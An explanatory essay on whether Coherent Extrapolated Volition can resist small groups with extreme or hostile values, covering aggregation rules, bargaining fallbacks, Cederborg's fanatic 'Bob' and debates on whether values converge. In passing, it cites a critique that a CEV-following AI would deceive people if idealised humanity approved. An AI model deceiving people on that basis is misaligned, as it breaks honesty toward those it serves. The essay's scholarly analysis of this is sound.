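# Can value extrapolation be made robust to small groups with extreme, non-negotiable values?

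## What value extrapolation is and why it needs a rule for disagreement

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person would want if she knew more, reasoned better and understood herself better. In artificial intelligence (AI) theory, it is one answer to what a machine far more capable than any human should do, if its builders could choose. The best-known version comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), who proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) that such a machine should act on the extrapolated wishes that humankind shares.

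Those wishes will not agree on everything. Some people may still want things that would be dreadful for everybody else, however much they learn and think, and the machine would have to combine their wishes with the rest. How far a small group of such people could get its way depends largely on how the machine combines the wishes, and Yudkowsky left that open in 2004.

CEV is a proposal for a future AI, and nobody has built anything like it. Developers of today's language models use far more modest methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys. Annotators judge a model's outputs, and developers use those judgments to train a scoring function that then steers the model. This also combines many people's opinions into one signal, but those are the annotators' current opinions about pieces of text. Arbital's *Coherent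 extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later and plainer statement of the idea, reserves CEV for builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals, and suggests it for their second advanced AI, never their first. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still call CEV their "own stab" at the problem in *Aligned to whom?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, the online companion to their 2025 book. They add that the choice of values is moot for now, because humanity cannot yet put any particular goals into an AI.

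### One person's wishes

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He wrongly guesses that it is in A and asks for that box. Fred chose A only because he thought it held the diamond, so a friend who knows the diamond is in B would not help him by handing over A. If Fred had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B. The step from decision to volition is so short here that people would just say Fred wants box B, and hardly anyone would call it extrapolation.

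Extrapolation is harder over longer steps. Yudkowsky next turns Fred into a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred's volition implies about an AI's code. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. He would have to face moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask, and a slightly different course of life might lead him to a different answer. Still, Fred's present wishes bear on the question, because even if he may not know what a paperclip is, he would not want anyone to build a machine that covers the solar system with them.

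Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how shaky an extrapolation is, and expects better ones to replace them. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, as when there is a 30% chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she would not want the banana if she got it but would complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it is to explain the extrapolated wish to her present self, and it ranges from wishes she would accept at once to wishes she would find incomprehensible.

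CEV idealises people in four ways. The first is to suppose that they *knew more*, as in the example of Fred's diamond. The second is to suppose that they *thought faster*. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week of thought, see a simpler way and prefer it.

The third is that they *were more the people they wished they were*, which brings in people's wishes about their own wishes. In one example, Fred has decided to murder Steve, and says that Steve hurts others and has to be stopped. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that this is a rationalisation and that he hates Steve. It would also find that Fred thinks hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred had less hatred in him, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include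 the murder.

The fourth is that they *had grown up farther together*. The AI should extrapolate people in one another's company, rather than as if each had made all her decisions alone, so that it includes the social influences that make them kinder.

### From one person to billions

The AI needs only a good model of Fred to extrapolate what he wants, but with billions of people it also needs a way to work out what they want collectively. In a remark quoted in LessWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky explains "coherent" to mean that the AI should act only on the parts of the extrapolated wishes that fit together, and should keep acceptable options open elsewhere. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, suitably extrapolated, might want a machine not to turn them into paperclips, but still disagree about pizza toppings however long they reflected. The AI should then stop people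 from being turned into paperclips without interfering in their choice of toppings.

Yudkowsky had reasons to expect a good deal of agreement. Many quarrels rest on different beliefs about facts, which more knowledge would settle, or on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that kind wishes reinforce each other in a way that hatreds do not. Two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well. But he insisted that the AI must not manufacture agreement, and that the attempt should stop safely if humankind turns out to want nothing coherent. Others are less hopeful about convergence. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing that counts CEV among its forerunners, does not assume that flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint.

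The result also depends on whose values are extrapolated. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that the AI extrapolate the values of all living humans. They consider this the obvious choice for people who would otherwise fight over whom to include, though they do not claim it is ideal. Animals and other beings would get some influence through the humans who care about them. Including everyone also means including anyone who wishes others harm.

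So the AI needs a test for when wishes agree well enough to act on, and Yudkowsky's 2004 paper gives one. He defines coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread out on the point at issue, with no strong disagreement to counter it. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. In his example, a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. He gives no unit of strength and no formula for weighing it against numbers, so it is unclear whether 1% could do the same by caring ten times as much.

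The test is lopsided on purpose. Yudkowsky wanted it to take less agreement to block something than to bring something about. The narrower the range of futures that people want to avoid, the less consensus the AI needs before it rules that range out; the narrower the range that they want to reach, the more it needs. Distance, muddle and spread also weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose that our remote future selves will probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That is a poor reason, Yudkowsky argues, to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, and quite a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. (A rule that listens this carefully for "no" may also hand a veto to a small group.)

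Yudkowsky then took back the rule requiring broad agreement, within the same paper. On rereading his draft, he decided that he had confused two versions of CEV. One was a lasting arrangement in which people's extrapolated wishes set the background rules of their world. The other was an "initial dynamic", a starting design meant to find out what arrangement people want and then put it in place, perhaps by rewriting itself completely. Requiring broad agreement might suit the lasting arrangement, but in a starting design it creates inertia, because people could hardly ever agree enough to move far from what the programmers first wrote. For example, if people have to compromise on how to get rid of compromise, they will almost never get rid of it. Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently strong win might have to be able to replace the starting design. He therefore made the rule optional, to be included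 in the starting design only if it caused no such inertia and did not require unrealistic unanimity.

The worry about entrenching a programmer's first guess is reasonable, but acting on it removes the only test of agreement that the paper had spelled out. Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky often writes as though majorities of extrapolated people would decide, and he grants that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. When a correspondent objected, he declined to write a bill of rights into the starting design because if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. On Arbital, CEV is "not necessarily a majority vote", and a few people who care intensely about animals could outweigh a great many who care only slightly the other way. These two rules would treat a small group with extreme wishes very differently.

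### Utilities, rules and fallbacks

Comparing such rules takes a few terms from economics and decision theory.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome to represent how strongly someone prefers it. GreaterWrong's *utility function* gives the example of an agent who assigns 5 to vanilla ice cream, 8 to chocolate and 0 to none. We can predict which gamble she will choose by multiplying the number for each outcome by its probability and adding the results. An even chance of chocolate or nothing is worth 4 to her, so she would rather have vanilla for certain, but she would give up the vanilla for a 70% chance of chocolate, which is worth 5.6. Doubling all her numbers would change none of these choices, so we can't conclude that she and another person want their ice cream equally because both assign it an 8, unless we first agree on a common scale. Any method that adds up utilities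 across people has to choose such a scale.

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. Social choice theory studies these procedures, and List (2013), in *Social choice theory*, describes it as a cluster of models and results rather than a single theory. Suppose three of five friends slightly prefer a curry house and the other two cannot eat anything on its menu. All five go to the curry house if they decide by majority vote. With the same preferences, they will probably go somewhere else under a rule that counts how much each of them minds.

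The *fallback outcome*, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point, is what happens if negotiation fails. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, but any one party can bring about the fallback by refusing. He mentions a couple who must choose between the park and the movies on a Sunday. Suppose they can divide the day however they like, but stay at home if they cannot agree. Let *t* be the share of the day spent at the movies. Her utility is *t* because she likes the movies, and his is 1 − *t* because he likes the park. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback. If a day at home is worth 0 to both of them, the product is *t*(1 − *t*), which is largest at *t* =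 0.5, so they split the day evenly.

Now suppose she enjoys staying in, so a day at home is worth 0.4 to her and still 0 to him. The product becomes (*t* − 0.4)(1 − *t*), which is largest at *t* = 0.7. She gets 70% of the day only because failing to agree would hurt her less than it would hurt him. A person can also gain in this way if the fallback is particularly bad for everyone else.

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* presents this as a way to compare two allocations of goods. If two colleagues each prefer the other's shift, swapping is a Pareto improvement as long as nobody else minds. The test uses people's own preferences, whatever they are. If a third colleague cannot bear to see the other two happy, the swap leaves him worse off and is not a Pareto improvement.

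### Two separate questions

Whether a few fanatics could control the result of CEV depends on whether fanatical values survive extrapolation and, if some do, on how much power the aggregation rule gives the people who hold them.

The story of Fred and Steve is encouraging on the former, but the murder drops out of Fred's volition only because he disowns the hatred behind it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to count only the desires that a person would want it to count, which offers no protection against someone who is still content to hate after learning and reflecting as much as anyone could ask. CEV also has no standard outside people's wishes that would overrule such a person. *Position* (2026), which argues for fixed requirements such as honesty and lawfulness, objects to this lack of an outside standard, because an AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity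 approved of some benevolent deception.

If a few people still want to harm others after extrapolation, a simple vote among billions would usually give them little influence, but other rules might give them a great deal. Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be safe to give an AI, noticed that the parliamentary version of CEV, in which imagined delegates negotiate on everyone's behalf, gives a large amount of extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake. He says nobody had pointed out this flaw for over a decade.

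## What makes a minority fanatical, and what counts as decisive influence

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how fanatics could shape the far future, defines fanaticism by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a readiness to use any means, including violence. The essay does not count people who merely have strong moral convictions as fanatics, such as Martin Luther King, who stayed open to evidence and opposed violence.

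A calm, well-informed and law-abiding person counts as a fanatic for this purpose if her extrapolated preferences are extreme and she sincerely holds them. Her temperament matters less than the content of her preferences, because extrapolation should correct her factual mistakes, and she has no need for violence if a delegate votes and bargains perfectly on her behalf. Preferences can be extreme in several ways, and a rule that handles one kind may fail badly with another.

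### Four kinds of extreme preference

A woman might give up nearly everything she owns to keep a road out of the wood where she scattered her parents' ashes. That is a *very strong preference*, but she would still trade it for something. She would let the road through to save her daughter's life, and she might accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of the road being built to cure her bad back. Most people have a few preferences like this.

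A *single-outcome preference* assigns the maximum utility to exactly one option and the minimum to all the others. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg imagines a man called Bob who has such a preference. If Bob wants a statue on the Moon exactly 100 metres tall, a statue of 99 metres is as bad to him as the end of the world. Cederborg contrasts him with Steve, an ordinary person whose best world is full of people leading pleasant lives. If a few of those people or their circumstances were slightly different, the world would still be nearly perfect for Steve, so a great many outcomes are close to his best. A great many are also close to his worst.

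Bob's preferences have an unusual shape, but they need not be unusually strong. Utilities have no natural common scale, so Bob's maximum is higher than anyone else's only if a rule makes it so, as some ways of summing utilities do. He can still trade, and would give up anything else for a slightly better chance of his statue, because nothing else matters to him.

Other people have a preference that no compensation can offset. Standard decision theory weighs utilities by probabilities, a method called expected utility theory, and it rules out such preferences by assuming an axiom called continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states this axiom for any three prospects A, B and C, where a person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C. There must then be some probability *p* at which she is indifferent between getting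 B for certain and a gamble that gives her A with probability *p* and C otherwise.

For example, let B be her life as it is, A the same life with one extra euro, and C a violent death. Suppose their utilities are 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The gamble is worth *p* − 1,000,000(1 − *p*), which is 0 when *p* is about 0.999999, so she would risk death for a euro if the risk was below about one in a million. People take small risks like this when they cross a busy road to save a euro. But if death were infinitely bad for her, the gamble would be infinitely bad at every *p* below 1, and she would prefer it to B only at *p* = 1. No probability would make her indifferent, which breaks the axiom.

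Theorists who drop the axiom can allow infinite utilities. They can also use a lexicographic utility, which replaces the single number with a list of numbers compared in order, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. Suppose a believer scores outcomes by sacrilege first and everything else second. She prefers (0, 0) to (−1, 1,000,000), and would still prefer it if the million were a trillion. Her delegate would reject any offer that raised the chance of sacrilege by even one in a billion, although he would accept one act of sacrilege to prevent two. An AI that adds up ordinary utilities cannot represent her faithfully. It has to either give sacrilege a finite weight, which she would reject, or let it outweigh everything that everybody else wants.

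A fanatic need not wish anyone ill. Knutsson, a philosopher who writes about suffering, reports fellow philosopher Bengt Brülde's view that there may well be suffering that no happiness can counterbalance. Someone who believed this might turn down a paradise for billions if it required torturing one child.

A *hostile preference* is a sincere wish that other people fare badly. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls people who have one "spoilants". His definition covers anyone who genuinely wants to invert other people's utilities, or who wants something else that happens to have the same effect, so a spoilant need not hate anybody. A hostile preference can be negotiable. Cederborg gives the example of Bill, who believes that every other human deserves to suffer but would give up on making them suffer if they offered him enough. A hostile preference can also be weak. Cederborg imagines a majority of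 51% who would find it "sort of nice" if an AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible.

People can combine these traits. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg describes a tiny group who consider everyone else a heretic and want an AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. They would still trade a small chance of that maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. Their hostility is extreme, yet they make trade-offs as continuity requires. Where delegates bargain, this willingness to trade makes them more dangerous than people who refuse all substitutes, because those people never strike a deal.

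### Real refusals and bluffs

A woman selling her house says that she will never take less than £300,000, when she would take £280,000. Her refusal is a tactic, and it works only while the buyer believes it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists this incentive to misrepresent one's resolve among the causes of war. People sometimes compromise even on values they profess as absolute. The essay says that imperial Japan arguably regarded surrender as an unthinkable disgrace, yet Japan surrendered after the second atomic bomb.

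An AI that extrapolated the seller's wishes would find out about the £280,000. Her delegate would then bargain for what she really wants, and everyone else could ignore her talk of £300,000. But if the AI inspects a sincere fanatic, it finds that he means what he says. Yudkowsky stipulates that his spoilants are not using their preference as a negotiating tactic, and Cederborg calls the position of his heretic-haters "non strategic".

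Reading people's true preferences might even help a sincere fanatic. The same essay suggests that in ordinary life, a fanatic's threats are easier to believe than his promises. His victims know that he thinks they are evil, so they have little reason to expect him to keep a bargain, and many bargains are never made. Delegates would not have this problem if they could see one another's true preferences and the AI carried out whatever they agreed to. A fanatic willing to show restraint in exchange for concessions could then make deals that he could not make today.

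### A minority worth listening to

An AI could avoid much of this trouble by ignoring how strongly people feel. Yudkowsky did not want that, because a few people care intensely about animals. On Arbital, he supposes that most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, and he thinks a small minority strongly opposed to it should be decisive. A vegan would then not need to seize control of the AI.

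In a parliamentary model, this protection draws on each person's limited influence, so a vegan who uses much of hers on animals has less left for everything else. Yudkowsky considers this reasonable, since the programmers have no particular reason to write her view into the machine ahead of anyone else's. The protection could also fail. In another of his scenarios, 90% of people would get so much out of being "God-Emperors" over artificial people that even a strong minority could not outweigh them.

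Suppose that 95 people out of 100 would each gain 1 unit of utility from a cheap but cruel way of farming, and the other five would each lose 30. A head count would allow the farming by 95 to 5, but a rule that sums utilities would forbid it, because 95 − 150 = −55. The same numbers could apply to a peaceful sect that wants to worship in its own way. If 95 people, including the sect, would each gain 1 unit from the worship being allowed, and five people who cannot bear the thought of it would each lose 30, a head count would again allow it and the summing rule would forbid it.

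Weighting preferences by intensity therefore helps both the vegans and the persecutors, and ignoring intensity helps neither. Helping only the vegans requires a rule that depends on something besides intensity, such as what a preference is about or whose life it concerns. Such a rule will sometimes be hard to apply. For example, one campaigner may want animals to stop suffering while another wants the people who ate them to suffer, and both would vote to close the same slaughterhouse.

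### Choosing, blocking and extracting

Any fair procedure gives a small group some influence, and nobody should worry if 1% of humanity shapes about 1% of the future. The group's influence is *decisive* if it can choose the outcome, block every outcome, or extract concessions far beyond its share of the population. What counts as "far beyond" is a matter of judgement.

A reviewer of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggested that the problem with hostile preferences could be shown with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. A similar example, with a cake and five people named Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Ed, is enough to distinguish the three forms of influence.

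*Choosing.* The five of them have to pick one of thirteen cake flavours. Each has 12 points to hand out, and the flavour with the most points wins. They all vote honestly, without conferring. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev would eat anything except liquorice, so they give one point to each of the other twelve flavours. Ed puts all 12 of his points on liquorice, which wins by 12 to 4, so he imposes the one flavour nobody else wanted. He has no way to stop the group from baking a cake, and nobody offers him anything.

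*Blocking.* This time they bake a cake only if all five agree on the flavour. Ed insists on liquorice, would rather have no cake than any other kind, and will not take anything in exchange. The others refuse liquorice, so there is no cake, which was nobody's first choice. Ed has stopped every cake, but he could not choose one and won no concession. Someone who values only a single outcome, like Cederborg's Bob, would have no reason to block here, because to him a lemon cake is exactly as bad as no cake.

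*Extracting.* The five now have a plain cake, and they will draw lots for who decides how to share it and whether anyone gets a spanking. If Ed wins, he will have the other four spanked, though he would give that up for enough cake. The others dread it so much that, before the draw, they promise him nearly the whole cake whoever wins, as long as he promises to have nobody spanked. Ed ends up with far more than a fifth of the cake, even though he had only a one-in-five chance of winning and could not have stopped the draw.

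### The same word in moral uncertainty

Philosophers also use "fanaticism" for a problem one person can have. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) consider people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Such a person can weight each theory's recommendations by her credence in it (how probable she thinks it is). But a theory she thinks almost certainly false may then still determine everything she does, because the stakes are enormous according to that theory.

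In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, under which saving the lives is worth 10 and the lie's harm is 0.01, so lying scores 9.99. He gives the remaining 1% to an absolutist theory under which lying is infinitely wrong. Since 1% of minus infinity is still minus infinity, Doug should apparently let the ten people die rather than lie.

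The sum has the same form if we replace theories with people and credences with shares of the population. One per cent of people with unlimited stakes would outweigh 99% with modest ones. Infinities can also leave the method unable to recommend anything. MacAskill and colleagues point out that Doug should also give a little credence to the view that failing to save the ten is absolutely wrong, so every option has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong. Two people with opposite infinite preferences could cause the same problem for an AI that adds up utilities.

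Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, for instance if there is a tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven, and that nobody has a wholly satisfactory answer to that either. They also suggest two remedies. Doug could treat absolutism as only ranking the options and award points by rank, so that no theory can swamp the rest. Or he could choose a common scale on which both theories treat a lie as equally bad, rather than one on which they treat saving a life as equally good. Lives then matter to the absolutist only as a tie-breaker, and Doug should lie even if his credence in utilitarianism is only one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. Both remedies have counterparts for groups of people, and the second shows that the verdict can depend heavily on the choice of scale, which the theories themselves do not supply.

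The comparison is limited because Doug can lose confidence in absolutism if he hears a good argument against it, whereas Bill's share of the population stays the same when other people conclude that he is wrong.

Cederborg gives a more important reason for caution in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a parliament of delegates to help one person settle disagreements among moral theories, and Yudkowsky borrowed it to settle disagreements among billions of people. A moral theory could coherently demand that a rival theory suffer as much as possible, and such a theory would dominate Bostrom's parliament too. But it would be very surprising for someone honestly trying to resolve her moral doubts to hold such a theory, whereas among billions of people some are bound to want to hurt others.

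*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* provides some evidence of how many people hold extreme values. It reports a survey in six countries that asked whether humanity should create hell, if it doesn't exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The researchers counted only respondents who agreed, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should be in unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. These respondents made up 11–14% of those surveyed in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The figures are shaky because only 1,084 of the 3,082 participants met the criteria for inclusion, the samples were not representative, and people answer such abstract questions unreliably. They also describe what people think today, before any extrapolation.

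## Would fanatical values survive extrapolation?

In May 2026, a reader of one of Cederborg's posts guessed that nobody's extrapolated values are fanatical. People who call for eternal torture are confused, the reader thought, and would not endorse it on reflection. If so, an AI could combine extrapolated wishes in almost any way without giving power to fanatics, because there would not be any. The reader gave no detailed argument, but one can be built from Yudkowsky's account of extrapolation:

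1. People hold fanatical values because they have false beliefs, because they have never examined their own hatred, or because they have lived apart from the people they condemn.
2. Extrapolation corrects the false beliefs, discards the hatred and ends the isolation.
3. When the cause of a fanatical value goes away, so does the value.

If all three premises hold for everyone, nobody stays a fanatic.

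### Why extrapolation might cure fanaticism

Suppose a man wants heretics burned because he thinks fire saves their souls. If fire does nothing for anyone's soul, he is making the same kind of mistake as Fred, who wanted the diamond and asked for box A when it was in box B. He would want the burnings to stop if he knew more.

Hatred is harder to remove than a mistaken belief, but the story of Fred and Steve suggests how extrapolation might remove it. Fred hopes to hate nobody, and he expresses this as a wish to become "a celestial being of pure energy". Yudkowsky supposes that Fred will one day learn that celestial beings are a myth, but that his wish to be free of hatred will keep growing. This is a medium-distance extrapolation, so Fred would need a good deal of education and argument to see it for himself.

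As for isolation, a man who has only heard about heretics from preachers might find it hard to want them tortured after living next door to some for thirty years.

Yudkowsky also replies to people who think humanity is too nasty for value extrapolation to work, asking what they are comparing humanity with. If a woman imagines a cruel future and recoils, the recoil comes from her own mind, and extrapolation would take it into account. That should reassure her about her own values, but her neighbour may imagine the same future and feel fine about it.

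Yudkowsky was not sure about the neighbour either. It seemed to him that most people want to be better than they are, but he called this "worthless reasoning" because it rested on intuition. He worried that only 20% of humanity might be nice after extrapolation, and that the rest might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent beings. These voters would be selfish rather than fanatical, since they would not care whether the torture happened. But if extrapolation might leave billions of people indifferent to torture, it is hard to be confident that nobody would favour it.

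The third premise also looks doubtful, because people often keep a value after they lose the belief that led to it. A boy might support a football club because his father tells him, wrongly, that his great-grandfather played for it. If he learns the truth at forty, he will probably go on supporting the club. Someone who learned as a child to want heretics punished may likewise go on wanting this for its own sake after he finds out that his original reasons were false.

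### A fanatic who makes no factual mistake

Cederborg's main counterexample is a man called Bob, who is not the Bob with the statue on the Moon. This Bob thinks that an AI powerful enough to punish heretics has a duty to do it, and that an AI that fails in this duty is unethical. He would rather have no such AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. (Under some rules, this would let him block everything that anyone else wants.)

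Cederborg argues that Bob's outlook consists of ordinary moral instincts. Most people think that some situations create duties, such as a trained firefighter's duty to try to rescue people from a burning building. Many also think badly of anyone who lets a wrongdoer off. If Allan sees Gregg commit a very serious crime and could call the police at no risk to himself but doesn't, many people would consider Allan deeply unethical. Many people also care about who is in charge, apart from how it affects their own lives. The only unusual part of Bob's outlook is his view of who the wrongdoers are, and people have often said that heretics deserve to burn in hell.

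Some of those people also believe that hell exists, and extrapolation would correct that belief if it is false. But in a discussion of the essay *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg separates the belief that hell exists from the norm that heretics deserve to be tortured there. Someone who accepts the norm and then learns that there is no hell might conclude that people should create one.

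Private diaries are decent evidence that some people sincerely believed heretics deserve eternal torture, and didn't just talk of hellfire to gain status. Cederborg points out that people used to fill these diaries with long meditations on whether they themselves deserved hell. They agonised over whether they were heretics, and took it for granted that heretics deserve eternal torture. He admits, though, that other people sometimes read a diary while its writer is still alive.

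The wish that some people should suffer isn't always a confusion that goes away with reflection. Some philosophers who have thought about punishment for years hold a milder relative of Bob's view. *Axiological Retributivism and the Desert Neutrality Paradox* describes the position that it can be good in itself for a sufficiently evil person to get what she deserves, even if it is bad for her. The philosopher Larry Temkin tests whether people are drawn to this position by asking them to imagine that Hitler, who feels no remorse, is enjoying a glorious afterlife and catches a cold. Anyone who thinks the cold makes things slightly better has some sympathy for retributivism. Other philosophers feel just as strongly that harm to a bad person is always bad in itself, and further argument has not resolved the disagreement. Retributivism doesn't require support for the eternal torture of heretics,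 because a retributivist can insist that punishment should be proportionate and that heresy deserves none.

Cederborg also expects Bob's view to be stable because it is simple. Bob regards an AI as unethical as soon as he sees that it lets heretics go unpunished, much as we regard someone who has committed a murder as a murderer whatever he does afterwards. Further thought might reveal an error in a long calculation of the AI's good and bad deeds, but Bob's verdict doesn't rest on one. Cederborg described the same attitude in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, where the fanatics regard any world whose fate an unethical AI has decided as a dark world, even if the heretics are no longer around.

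Unlike Fred, Bob does not disown the attitude behind his wish, and he would be horrified to learn that an AI had extrapolated him into someone who forgives heretics. So an AI that takes seriously what Bob wants to want has a reason to leave his view unchanged.

Although Bob's instincts are common, people who combine them as he does could still be rare. If one person in ten had each of the three instincts strongly enough, and the instincts were independent, only one person in a thousand would have all three. Fewer still would apply them to heretics and prefer no AI at all to an unethical one. Simple moral reactions can also change when people learn more. For example, someone might instinctively regard every soldier who runs away as a coward until he reads about shell shock. Cederborg can stipulate that no such discovery would move Bob, but whether any real person is like that is an empirical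 question. He concedes that Bob sounds unusually bitter, that some fanatics would back down when faced with real danger, and that others would give up their moral outlook for a reward as small as a nice cake. He claims only that among billions of people, at least one would do neither.

### Martin Randall's objections

Martin Randall, who discussed Bob with Cederborg at length, doubted that Bob's view would survive extrapolation. He noted that heretics already go unpunished, so an AI that leaves them unpunished makes nothing worse in that respect. Bob also tolerates trade that benefits both fanatics and heretics, so it is unclear why he could not tolerate an AI that does the same. Bob would not mind a non-punishing AI if there were no heretics, which suggested to Randall that Bob objects to the AI only as a means to getting heretics punished.

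Cederborg answered that Bob objects to the AI for its own sake. A world without a superintelligence and a world with a lenient one both contain unpunished heretics, but only the second has an unethical AI in charge. This seems right, because people often have basic values that apply only in certain circumstances. A mother who wants her children to treat each other fairly would not want this if she had no children, but she does not want fairness merely as a means to something else.

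Randall's other objections concern extrapolation itself. He suggested that heresy might mean nothing to people who know the true cosmology, so if Bob condemns people for denying a god who does not exist, he may have to give up the category. This would change the minds of many religious fanatics, but Bob could define heretics by what they do or say, and a fanatic could condemn people for their politics without mentioning a god. Randall also thought that his own moral differences from other people come largely from his experiences, knowledge and reflection. Extrapolation would remove those differences and leave only the effects of people's genes and of the order in which they learned things. He did not claim that this must stop Bob from valuing the punishment of heretics. But he thought that if Bob still regarded the existence of a non-torturing AI as infinitely bad, no form of CEV could work,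 and the priority would be for the attempt to fail without creating an AI that tortures people.

He later rewrote Bob's view as a chain of five principles, including the principle that no amount of good can make up for a single forbidden act. Cederborg rejected most of the chain because a view with fewer parts is more common and harder to change. Bob may well think that people can make up for most wrongs, by showing regret or even by paying enough money, and still regard a lenient AI as unethical.

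Randall then gave some rough probabilities, with a warning that they were neither stable nor precise:

- 20% that views like Bob's would not survive extrapolation, for instance because there are objective moral truths or because the views turn out to be incoherent.
- 50% that some change would benefit everyone without going against Bob's views. For example, the delegates might create an AI that is unable to punish heretics and so has no duty to.
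- 80% that the delegates, who know everything and have reflected for an eternity, would find some ingenious solution.
- 20% that people like Bob would nevertheless leave no change that is acceptable to everyone.

Only the first of these figures is about survival, and it implies that even Bob's main critic saw an 80% chance that Bob's views would survive extrapolation. The critic put more hope in clever delegates. If the three solutions were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, which is 8% rather than 20%. But they may not be independent, since a fanatic who resists one solution is likely to resist others.

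Cederborg did not think that objective moral truths would help. Suppose Bob discovers that the true morality forbids him to punish heretics. If he wants above all to do whatever the true morality requires, he will change his mind. Otherwise, he can accept the discovery as a fact and still want to punish them. He might have to say that the AI conflicts with his values instead of calling it "unethical", but he would dislike it just as much.

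### Does reason make people's values converge?

This exchange rests on an old philosophical dispute over whether people who knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly would want the same things. They would probably agree on the facts. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same prior probabilities cannot disagree about the probability of an event if each one's estimate is common knowledge between them. But the theorem doesn't apply to their aims. Two people can agree exactly on how much a punishment would hurt and still disagree about whether to impose it, because one of them wants it to hurt.

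Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, gives the best-known example of someone whose aims do not converge with ours. He imagines an ideally coherent Caligula who aims solely to maximise the suffering of others. This Caligula knows all the facts, makes no logical errors, has no conflicting desires and does not wish to be kinder. If such a person is possible, information and coherence are not enough to make people good.

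Sharon Street (2009, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*) accepts the uncomfortable implication that this Caligula would have good reason to torture people, because she thinks a person's reasons depend on that person's own values. She makes this easier to accept by stressing how strange he would be. Real people who are cruel also want friends, admiration, safety and a good opinion of themselves, and a critic can appeal to these wishes. A being who cared only about others' suffering would be more like an alien than like any human we know.

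The title of her paper refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony on a Tuesday than a slight ache on a Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out one of Street's readings, on which the man's preferences change at midnight, so when Tuesday comes he regrets scheduling an agonising operation. His earlier and later selves are then in conflict. Extrapolation could help this man because it can predict his regret, but it cannot help Caligula in the same way because Caligula never regrets anything.

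Caligula may be less coherent than he looks. The most ambitious argument for this is in Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), the lectures that Gibbard was discussing. Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether they should act on it. To answer, a person needs some idea of who she is, such as a mother, a doctor or a citizen. She could give up any one of these identities, but because she is human, she needs at least one to have any reasons at all. So if she values anything, Korsgaard argues, she must value her own humanity.

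Korsgaard next argues that someone who values her own humanity must also value everyone else's. She thinks reasons, like the meanings of words, are not private. Suppose a man torments a stranger, who asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. He would resent it, and not merely dislike it, because he would think his tormentor had a reason to stop. But then he has to admit that the stranger's humanity gives him a reason to stop too. If this is right, Caligula contradicts himself whenever he resents an injury, and anyone who thought for long enough would notice the contradiction.

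The argument depends on Caligula's resentment. A Caligula who only dislikes being hurt, and doesn't think anyone has a reason to spare him, can answer the stranger without contradicting himself. It also isn't clear that the argument works against Bob, who may happily agree that he should be punished if he becomes a heretic. Immanuel Kant, whose ethics inspired Korsgaard's, valued humanity as highly as anyone and still held that a society about to dissolve itself should first execute the last murderer in its prisons. Respect for humanity might rule out eternal torture, but we would need a further argument to show that it rules out punishment.

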